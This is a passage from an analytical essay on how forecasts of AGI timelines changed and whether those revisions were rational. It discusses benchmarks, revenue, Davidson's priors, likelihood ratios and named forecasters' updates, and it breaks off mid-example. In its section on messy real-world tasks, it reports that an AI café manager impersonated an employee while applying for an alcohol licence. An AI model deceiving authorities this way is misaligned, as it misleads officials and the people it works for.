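AI 2027's authors later judged most of its descriptive claims to be on schedule. For example, AI agents for everyday errands appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, as predicted. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the authors later estimated the lead at zero to two months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid change it describes for 2027 would begin late that year and last until mid-2029. That pace is well short of what AI 2027 forecast, but it could still be faster than nearly everyone else had forecast.

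Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own predictions for 2025 were also too high on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath, though she still finished third of the 421 participants. In 2026 she underestimated progress, so she does not seem to have a fixed bias toward slow progress.

Most of the late milestones in the surveys were in games and robotics, where Levermore also found slower progress than the 2016 researchers had predicted. Those researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. According to Alexander's 2023 grading, AI had done none of these. Angry Birds was the only milestone outside the researchers' 90% range, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 again expected AI to reach it before any other.

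Company leaders have expected AI to change work sooner than it has. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport, in an essay on AI in the workforce, treats this prediction as a failure. Coding was a partial exception, since Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September. But sales of a coding tool do not show that companies' output changed in the way Altman described.

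Progress on everyday organising has also been slow. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to arrange a child's birthday party, including invitations, food and a budget, by the end of 2026. In August she still could not find a documented case, although AI seemed to have every skill required. She also had not heard of AI organising a wedding without human help, and thought she would have, because people would gladly pay for it.

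### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the surprise

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks. This is partly because forecast organisers prefer questions with answers nobody can dispute, and developers can most easily train AI on tasks with clear answers. Cotra acknowledged that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favoured AI.

A Metaculus tournament that began before ChatGPT allows a rough test of this objection, because many of its questions were not about benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, were slightly too high, but chance could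 explain the difference.

Forecasters were too pessimistic about some measures connected with AI, but not all. Some of the others, however, had little to do with AI's abilities. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted the papers posted over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines.

Developers can also raise a score without making a model much better at anything else. SWE-Bench Verified is a likely example, since companies advertise their results on it and some employ people to improve them. But forecasters knew this in 2024, and several gave it as a reason to expect high scores. The median forecast turned out too high. In 2023, targeting a test mattered more for some records than others. OpenAI set the MATH record by giving GPT-4 further training on mathematics, whereas GPT-4 set the MMLU record without special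 training, because it was a generally better model. Hypermind's users made their least accurate forecasts that year on MMLU.

High scores can also partly reflect memorization, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark questions and answers. Researchers call this problem contamination. Steinhardt's rules banned training on the test questions, and he excluded one MATH result, about ten points higher than an ordinary method gave, because its developers had used forbidden data. He could not fully check GPT-4's training data because OpenAI had not published enough about it. Contamination could therefore explain some of the early surprise on MATH and MMLU.

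Memorisation cannot explain the olympiad results. The organisers write new problems every year, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. In July 2026 several systems achieved perfect scores. A model also cannot have memorised the answer to a mathematical question that nobody had solved. The most surprising results are therefore among the least open to this objection, although they all come from mathematics, where a proof can be checked step by step. METR's tasks have a similar limitation. METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all of them involve software or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task.

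Revenue is the best evidence outside benchmarks that AI progress surprised forecasters. The AI Digest forecasters expected three leading companies to be earning a total of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given the forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, so with the right figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion. Customers were evidently willing to pay for AI much sooner than even this bullish group expected, though a company can earn billions from software that does only a small part of each customer's job.

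## How large a revision the evidence justified

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on many benchmarks after 2021. How far a forecast of AGI should move in response depends on the size of the surprise, what the forecaster believed beforehand, and how likely the same results were if AGI was still far away.

### A starting point that ignores AI's abilities

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been in isolation since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Each year this person hears how many people and how much computation the field is using, and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

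Davidson's model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of success after N failures and no successes is 1/(N + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth would have had to be 91% confident of AGI within ten years.

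Davidson therefore chose the first year's chance by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that scientists were deliberately trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the rule becomes:

chance of AGI next year = 1 / (300 + years of failure)

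On this model, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance of achieving it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which adds up to about 4% by 2036. Those failures alone could not justify a forecast below about 5% for that date. Someone who gave one that low must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries.

Counting calendar years ignores how fast the field was growing. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when Davidson counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. He gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30% and reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

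A commenter on the *Grokking* summary called the method useless, because no clear "first trial" exists and its chance of success is no guide to the chances of later ones. Davidson admitted that his inputs were highly subjective. His model is also sensitive to how many separate problems remain. If AGI needs two more independent achievements, and researchers have sought both since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. With three, the chance is 0.8%. But independence is a strong assumption, because it means that solving a thousand earlier problems would provide no evidence about how difficult the last three are.

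Davidson offered 8% as a starting point to be adjusted. He said the obvious gap between existing AI and AGI should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, while expert surveys and Cotra's work should raise the chance for the coming decades.

### One forecaster's revision

Consider a forecaster in early 2020 who does take account of AI itself. She gives a 15% chance that enlarging current methods will be enough for AGI, and in that case she expects AGI by 2040 with 70% probability. She gives the other 85% to the view that AGI needs breakthroughs nobody has yet made, which leaves only a 10% chance by 2040. Her overall forecast is:

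0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 10% = 19%

This is about twice the 9% that Davidson's model implies for 2040, and somewhat below the 25% implied by Cotra's 2020 forecast. (Both figures come from drawing a straight line between published dates, as do the other chances for 2040 below.)

She then sees a result that is twice as likely if scaling suffices than if breakthroughs are needed. Her odds that scaling suffices rise from 15:85 to 30:85, or 26%, and her forecast for AGI by 2040 rises from 19% to 26%. If the result had been five times as likely instead of twice, her probability that scaling suffices would have risen to 47% and her forecast to 38%.

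Results about scaling alone cannot move her forecast above 70% or below 10%, because even if she knew which hypothesis was true, she would still be unsure how long AGI would take. She would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11 for 2040 to become her median.

### Why five benchmark gains are not five pieces of evidence

She could reach that ratio too quickly by counting related benchmark gains as separate evidence. A larger model usually improves at many things at once, whether or not scaling will eventually produce AGI. If a new model improves on five benchmarks and each gain has a ratio of 2, multiplying them gives 32 and a 61% chance of AGI by 2040. But multiplying is valid only if, on each hypothesis, one gain doesn't make the others more or less likely.

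The correct method is to judge how surprising each gain is given the previous ones. Suppose that, after the first, each further gain has a 90% chance if scaling suffices and an 80% chance if it does not. The first gain still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.125, so the combined ratio for all five is about 3.2.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance that scaling suffices | AGI by 2040 |
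|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15% | 19% |
| One gain | 2 | 26% | 26% |
| Five related gains | 3.2 | 36% | 32% |
| One strong result | 5 | 47% | 38% |
| Enough to make 2040 the median | 11 | 67% | 50% |
| Five gains wrongly treated as independent | 32 | 85% | 61% |

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and reports a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different fields correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same field (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that two to eight underlying components captured 90% of the variation in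 three large collections of scores, so a few tests could predict most of the rest.

These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, agree much less with one another. When *Messier* (2026) ranked models on many such tests, the largest common factor explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variation. A forecaster may therefore learn more from a gain in operating software or handling a company's workflows than from another exam result.

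Correlations between models make it very hard to defend multiplying the likelihood ratios for five benchmark gains as if the gains were separate discoveries. The correlations are not enough to calculate the combined likelihood ratio, because a forecaster also needs to know how predictable each gain was under each hypothesis.

### Reasons for a high ratio

Much the same method improved AI performance in writing, mathematics and programming. If AGI required a different invention for each kind of thinking, these gains should have come at different times and from different methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension describes scores on 39 benchmarks well. Such broad gains are more probable if scaling is enough to reach AGI, although a forecaster can count this pattern only once.

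AI has also done things that people had said it could not do without a new approach. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who studied in 2013 which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, an assumption that generative AI later overturned.

Rob Wiblin describes a more recent case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast review recorded in July. In autumn 2025, he recalls, many people in the industry thought AI agents would be of little use until they became a hundred times more reliable, could learn continually from experience, or had some other major redesign. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 whole projects. Wiblin knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles. The best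 explanation he had heard was that more data, computation and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) had made each step reliable enough for a long chain of steps to work.

How much the arrival of useful agents should count depends on how many other obstacles a sceptic had in mind. Suppose she had assigned a third of her probability for "breakthroughs are needed" to the claim that useful agents need one, and the rest to other obstacles. Useful agents then rule out only that third, so even if scaling was certain to produce them, the likelihood ratio in favour of scaling is only 1.5. A sceptic who had named agents as the only obstacle would have to revise far more. Forecasters also need to count the named obstacles that remain, because a list of only those overcome will always make scaling look good.

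### Reasons for a low ratio

Most of the impressive results come from what Wiblin calls clean tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on these by letting it make many attempts and rewarding the successful ones. Running a company is much messier, since a decision's effects may take months to appear and nobody may ever know whether it was right.

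Wiblin compared tests of increasing realism. On OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of tasks in September 2025. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to the leading model's less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were AI systems. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, typical final balances rose from $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but its creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which consists of a month's office work, the leading model fully completed about 3% of the tasks.

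Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, went further and put models in charge of real businesses. Its café in Stockholm opened and served coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and it impersonated an employee while applying for an alcohol licence. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin adds that most cafés opened by humans also fail.

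Reliability is a separate problem. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds on about a third of tasks at its 50% time horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle third, but a company still needs staff for the tasks the model never completes.

The people METR timed had never seen the software they were working on. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it well might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time, so a task counted as a day's work might take that employee only an hour or two. Much of this advantage comes from knowledge gained on the job, which current models do not build up in the same way.

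These failures should lower belief in scaling only slightly, because AI would probably still be a poor café manager in 2026 even if scaling is going to produce AGI in the 2030s. Suppose the failures had an 80% chance of occurring if scaling is enough and a 95% chance if breakthroughs are needed. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which would lower a 38% forecast to about 34%.

The gap between clean and messy work would be better evidence if anyone knew whether it was closing. Wiblin says that no existing test can show this, because no common scale measures both kinds of work. No one has published how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, either. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough for AGI. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at running a research project.

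### Erdil's case for 2045

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. He argued that benchmarks cannot show how close AI is to this, so he looked at revenue. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. But industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

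Erdil reached a similar date by estimating computing power. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as human brains use for the same work, because evolution has made brains efficient at everyday tasks that are hard for AI. He projected that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He still gave full automation a 30% chance within ten years. He also saw about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, software would briefly improve ten times faster without much more hardware.

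Some of the expectations Erdil used to support his view have held up badly. He thought AI would lose much of its cost advantage as it took on longer tasks, but Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis in which the cost of successful AI work stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew. Erdil also saw no reason for revenue per chip to rise much. By July 2026, renting a chip model from 2022 cost 50% more than it had in December, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annualised rate of 700%. This evidence weakens his case for an early slowdown but doesn't address his objection that AI researchers would still need more chips and real-world data to make rapid progress, which Wiblin also thinks could be right.

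Wiblin shortened his own timeline by only about a year. He counted five developments in favour of earlier AGI, including useful agents and revenue, and one against, AI's failures at messy work. Progress on METR's tasks was impressive, but he had expected it, so it did not change his forecast.

### The forecast at four dates

The table below follows the forecaster who began at 19% through the next six years. The combined ratio at each date is a judgment. The lower ratios suit someone who treats most gains as one continuing success of language models, and the higher ones suit someone who thinks agents and original mathematics added a good deal of new information. Each ratio covers all the evidence since early 2020, so the ratios are not multiplied from row to row. Forecasters used different definitions of AGI, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

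| Date | Combined ratio | Defensible chance of AGI by 2040 | Chance implied by published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After GPT-3 (late 2020) | 1.5–3 | 23–31% | Cotra 25%; Irpan 30% |
| After GPT-4 (2023) | 3–6 | 31–41% | Surveyed researchers 36%; Irpan 38% |
| Late 2025 | 4–10 | 35–48% | Erdil 40%; Metaculus over 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | 5–20 | 38–57% | Expert panel 22%; AI Futures Project far higher |

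People interpreted GPT-3 very differently. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, had not expected such a large increase in size to keep improving performance. But in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that people at first scoffed at the GPT-3 paper, because a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on many tests. A single family of models could reasonably justify a ratio of 2 or 3, but hardly 10.

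The forecast in Irpan (2020), *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, fell within the range for that year, but it was a large change from his 2015 forecast. In 2015 he had given AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050, which put 40% of his probability into just five years. Nobody had evidence for such precision. Part of his 2020 revision therefore corrected a distribution that had been too narrow, and that part would have been justified without GPT-3.

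By 2023 larger models had improved at exams, mathematics and programming, and a little extra training had made them follow instructions. The researchers whom Grace's team surveyed that October gave dates that imply a probability of about 36% by 2040. ChatGPT may well have prompted their sudden revision, but the revision stayed within what the evidence could support. Cotra's median was already 2040 in 2022 and Lifland's was 2038 in January 2024, which put both at 50% or more by 2040, above the range. Cotra had begun with much more than 15% confidence in scaling, so she needed less evidence to reach her estimate.

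The starting point matters even more in late 2025. To reach a 60% chance by 2040, someone who gave scaling 15% in 2020 needs a likelihood ratio of 28, while someone who gave it 50% needs only 5. Two people could therefore agree about what reasoning models and METR's results showed and still have medians many years apart. GPT-5 had fitted the existing trend, and useful agents appeared only at the end of the year, so Erdil's 40% and a median in the early 2030s were both reasonable. The early-2030s median required more initial confidence in scaling, or a belief that AGI would follow quickly if scaling worked.

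The case for the upper half of the range was stronger in autumn 2026 than in July. Wiblin had noted that Anthropic's Mythos model brought six months of progress in three, but that the old pace seemed to return over the next two months. He said another acceleration would be a big deal. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Wiblin had also been unsure what to make of an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, because it was one result and OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions.

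The expert panel's 22% was below the range even before these results, partly because the panel used a demanding definition of AGI. In the October Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. That is close to the 53% our forecaster would give after evidence with a ratio of 5, although a share of respondents is not a probability.

Even if she became certain that scaling suffices, she would give AGI only a 70% chance by 2040. No likelihood ratio can therefore bring her to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The Project mainly differs from her in expecting AGI to follow sooner if scaling works, because it thinks AI will speed up AI research. Her 70% should also change somewhat, because effective compute grew faster than people expected in 2020, which favours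 a higher figure, and six years have passed without AGI, which favours a slightly lower one. Raising the 70% to 85% would move the range for autumn 2026 to 45–68%.

### Broad distributions and their critics

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a probability distribution broad enough to include both short and long timelines. Well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Anyone confident in a narrow range of dates must think that equally informed people who expect other dates are very unlikely to be right, and Ord sees no good basis for that. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

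Ord also points out that people known for short timelines often have broad probability distributions. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval extended beyond 2050. Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 is a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier, which gives some support to having chosen a date between theirs.

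One objection is that Ord's milestone is vague. He describes AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, that doubles the rate of technological progress, or that makes half of all people permanently unemployable. These could happen many years apart, so some of the breadth of his forecast may come from uncertainty about what he is forecasting. Ord accepts that they could happen at different times but knows of no precise milestone that would serve as well. If he forecast the automation of 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date related to the changes he cares about.

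Another critic, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, replied that deferring to other experts changed this estimate very little. The critic usually publishes numbers that give other people's opinions less weight, so that forecasters do not end up repeating one another. Such copying would weaken Ord's argument from disagreement and is a reason to find out where each forecast came from, but it does not show that the critic's judgement is better than that of an equally informed opponent.

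Davidson showed that someone who averages two models will contradict herself if she never changes their weights as time passes. In his example, a button is equally likely to be a dud or to have a 50% chance of making a sound at each press. A person who keeps the weights at one half after every silent press will give a 58% chance that three presses produce a sound, but also a 50% chance that the button never will. The same applies to an average of experts. Suppose Ord's reader gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another who gives 10%. If 2030 ends without AGI, the reader should lower the first forecaster's weight to 36% and raise the second's to 64%.

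## Whether the revisions were predictable in advance

Ord's reader can work out today how she will change her mind if 2030 ends without AGI, so there is nothing wrong with foreseeing a revision. Most AGI dates moved earlier several times after 2020, and critics of the forecasters make the broader complaint that people who keep revising in one direction should have seen the next revision coming and made it at once. If they are right, the steady shortening of timelines is itself evidence of irrationality, regardless of what AI could do.

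### What a rational forecaster can expect

The complaint relies on the conservation of expected evidence, which takes two lines to derive. Let A be AGI by 2040, and let E be a result the forecaster might see next year:

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E)

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

If a forecaster revises correctly after learning whether E happened, her belief in A will become either P(A given E) or P(A given not E). Her present belief is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks E and not E are.

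A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, which limits how often her beliefs can rise sharply. Suppose she gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and thinks she may later give it 50% or more. The chance of that rise can be at most 20%, because a higher chance would put her average later probability above 10%. By the same reasoning, her probability never has more than a 50% chance of doubling. A single rise from 10% to 50% is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is irrational, since it could happen to up to one in five rational forecasters who start at 10%.

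In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to fears of an AI catastrophe. He pointed out that people often misstate the rule as a claim that nobody can predict the direction of their next revision. One of his examples, which he got from Katja Grace, is a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. There is an 80% chance that you will pass no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero. You can predict that your estimate will probably rise, but the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 8%.

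A reader of Carlsmith's essay described a similar case in which the rises continue for years. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance. She thinks that each year AI has a 10% chance of stalling for good, which would reduce her forecast to zero. Each year without a stall raises her forecast by about a ninth, so ten such years would bring it to 29% without any mistake on her part. She could have predicted each rise with 90% confidence, and the chance of all ten occurring was 35%.

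These predictable rises must be small compared with the fall they balance. Carlsmith used this point to criticise his own earlier estimate. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. That implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived, and he realised he would be much more frightened than that when he faced it. He soon more than doubled his estimate and decided that the original had been too low.

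He had also expected language models to improve quickly, yet he was shaken when he tried the new ones. He concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected things he already knew. Some forecasters probably made the same mistake about timelines. Someone who had thought in 2021 that a model as good as GPT-4 would probably exist by 2023 had little reason to shorten her timeline much when it did. The Hypermind forecasters, who had expected far lower scores, had more reason to revise theirs a lot. A list of AGI dates is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't include what each person had expected.

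### Why median dates are a poor test

The conservation rule applies to the probability of an event, but most histories of AGI forecasts record median dates, which drift later as years pass without AGI. For example, someone who always gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in the coming year has a median of 2054 at the start of 2020, and she knows in advance that it will move one year later for each year without AGI.

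Her probability of AGI by a fixed date behaves differently. At the start of 2020, she gives a 45.5% chance that AGI will arrive within 30 years. She thinks there is a 98% chance that it will not arrive in the first year, in which case her probability for the same deadline will fall to 44.3%. If it does arrive, her probability will rise to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, these average to 45.5%, so she expects no change on average. But AGI had not arrived by 2026, and in histories where it has not arrived, a fixed-date probability should fall slightly unless other evidence raises it.

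A median forecast can also be likely to move a long way in one direction and have no chance of moving in the other. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2035 if scaling is enough and in 2075 if it is not. She thinks there is a 40% chance that scaling is enough, so her median is 2075. Next year's results have a 75% chance of raising that probability to 52% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 4%. The average of her possible later beliefs is 40%, the same as her current belief, as it should be. But the first outcome would move her median 40 years earlier, while the second would leave it unchanged. An observer who saw only her dates would think she had ignored an obvious trend.

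Kokotajlo's early forecasts are a milder real example. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that these forecasts correspond to medians of about 2070 and 2050. The 20-year shift in the median therefore reflects a rise of ten percentage points, which requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

### The Metaculus forecast

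Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* how near the forecast dates on Metaculus were by March of that year. A commenter fitted a straight line to the past forecasts for the stricter question and found that the predicted date had moved 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. On that trend, the predicted date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and a meeting date four months sooner. When the commenter used only forecasts made since the start of 2022, the slope rose to 16 years per year and the meeting date moved to 31 October 2023.

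Both dates passed without AGI, and the Metaculus forecast stopped following its 2022 trend. It was about 2033 in March 2023. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), it was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and moved to November 2033 by the end of the year. That was about the same date as almost three years earlier. Forecasters must still have seen some encouraging evidence in that time, because the passing years alone would have pushed the date later.

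Other commenters in Chris_Leong's thread interpreted the same points differently. Gwern saw an inverted V, with the date drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping quickly. He could not think of any event around December 2021, when the drop seemed to begin, that would explain it. Another commenter saw one steep drop in early 2022 and a roughly flat line after it, but thought the data were too noisy to tell which month the turn came in. The straight line implied that the date would keep falling by large amounts, while the single drop implied hardly any further change. People looking at the whole series could not agree on its shape, so forecasters who had seen only part of it could hardly have known which way it would go next.

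One commenter objected to the slogan that anyone who is going to update should "update all the way". People with early access to language models might have expected GPT-4, but outsiders had heard the same breathless claims about AI as about cryptocurrency scams. Until they tried a system, they could not tell whether it worked or, like IBM's Watson, did not. The public release gave them new evidence, even if the technology was already familiar to its developers.

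### Individual forecasters from 2023 to 2026

A group's forecast can change because different people answer, so revisions by named individuals are more informative. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts that their authors had revised or restated, including those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra, Erdil, Hassabis, Metaculus and the forecasting company FutureSearch itself. It defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

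Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and the beginning of 2025, though that of the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025, most of those that changed moved later, including those of Metaculus and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

AGI forecasts moved later in 2025, which counts against the claim that they only ever got shorter. 80,000 Hours gives technical reasons for the change. Early that year, many people hoped that training AI to reason about mathematics and code would also make it good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. An employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one way progress could have been very fast. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning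 models also turned out to come from giving them longer to think, and companies could not repeat that increase without far more chips.

Forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 were responding to a hope that had failed. But 80,000 Hours was not confident in the pessimists' reasoning, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an older method gave diminishing returns. Nobody could be sure they would do so again, but a forecaster who gave that pattern more weight would have lengthened her timeline less in 2025 and had less to reverse in 2026.

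Reversals can be rational, but a long series of them would be suspicious. If a forecaster updates rationally, a 20% belief has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a 30% belief has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. A full cycle therefore has at most a 58% chance, and ten cycles in a row have less than a 0.5% chance. The chart has one turn towards later dates and one back, which is well within what rational updating could produce.

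FutureSearch's author wrote that good Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, but that he felt he could predict his own. He took this as evidence that he should update immediately. Carlsmith's river example shows that such a feeling does not always justify an update. He should have updated only if the revisions he thought possible, weighted by probability, did not cancel out.

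The chart is weak evidence of irrationality for other reasons. FutureSearch's author grouped the forecasts into four dates, approximated the ranges, and admitted that fitting some forecasters to his definition was "a bit of a stretch". People who have not changed their minds also have less reason to publish a new forecast. Forecasters who all move the same way in the same four months are probably reacting to the same AI systems, so their agreement is closer to one independent observation than to ten.

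Lifland's history fits the critics' description best. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. In 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had a little more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he put the chance at about 20%, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2036. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%, though applying this limit to Lifland means ignoring the change from transformative AI to AGI.

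Either Lifland saw evidence he would have thought fairly unlikely, or his original 10% was too low. Both are probably partly true, since benchmark progress surprised him and he had been discounting short timelines because of who held them. He then lengthened his timelines twice in 2025, to 2033 and then 2035, before shortening them again in 2026. His record has long runs of revisions in each direction, as would happen if he adjusted to evidence too gradually. But two runs are too few to establish that, and he had separate reasons for several of the revisions.

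### When the model changes

Lifland's move to 2035 followed early results from the AI Futures Model of December 2025. With his typical inputs, the model behind AI 2027 had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years approximately as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
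| Computation and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research progress also depends on computation for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came directly from AI making slower progress on METR's 80% time horizon than the old model had predicted. The Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. For example, the old model contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never get harder to find.

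Conservation of expected evidence applies awkwardly to a correction like this. The rule describes someone who already knows everything her assumptions imply, and who would therefore have no hidden assumption to find. Critics ask why the forecasters did not revise earlier, and here the reason is that they had not yet noticed the mistake.

Forecasters can still allow for mistakes they have not found. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to have unknown faults. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He made a similar adjustment to the new model, moving its date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He soon dropped the extra delay, and by April 2026 his date was mid-2030.

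Kokotajlo came closer to predicting his own revision. In December 2025 he wrote that private information pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his next update, planned for within a few months when he knew more, to be towards shorter timelines too. In April he moved his Automated Coder date earlier by more than a year. If he had expected to move earlier on average, he should have done so in December, but waiting was consistent if he thought a small move earlier was likely and a large move to a later date was possible. He had some reason to expect news in the other direction, because he had written that a slowdown in AI progress over the next year or two was more likely than not. He and his colleagues subtitled the April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", according to the AI Futures Project's listing.

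### Measuring total movement

Judging these cases one by one requires an opinion about what each piece of evidence meant. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test that doesn't require such an opinion. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

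In their example, someone will watch two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts by giving this a 25% chance, so her uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

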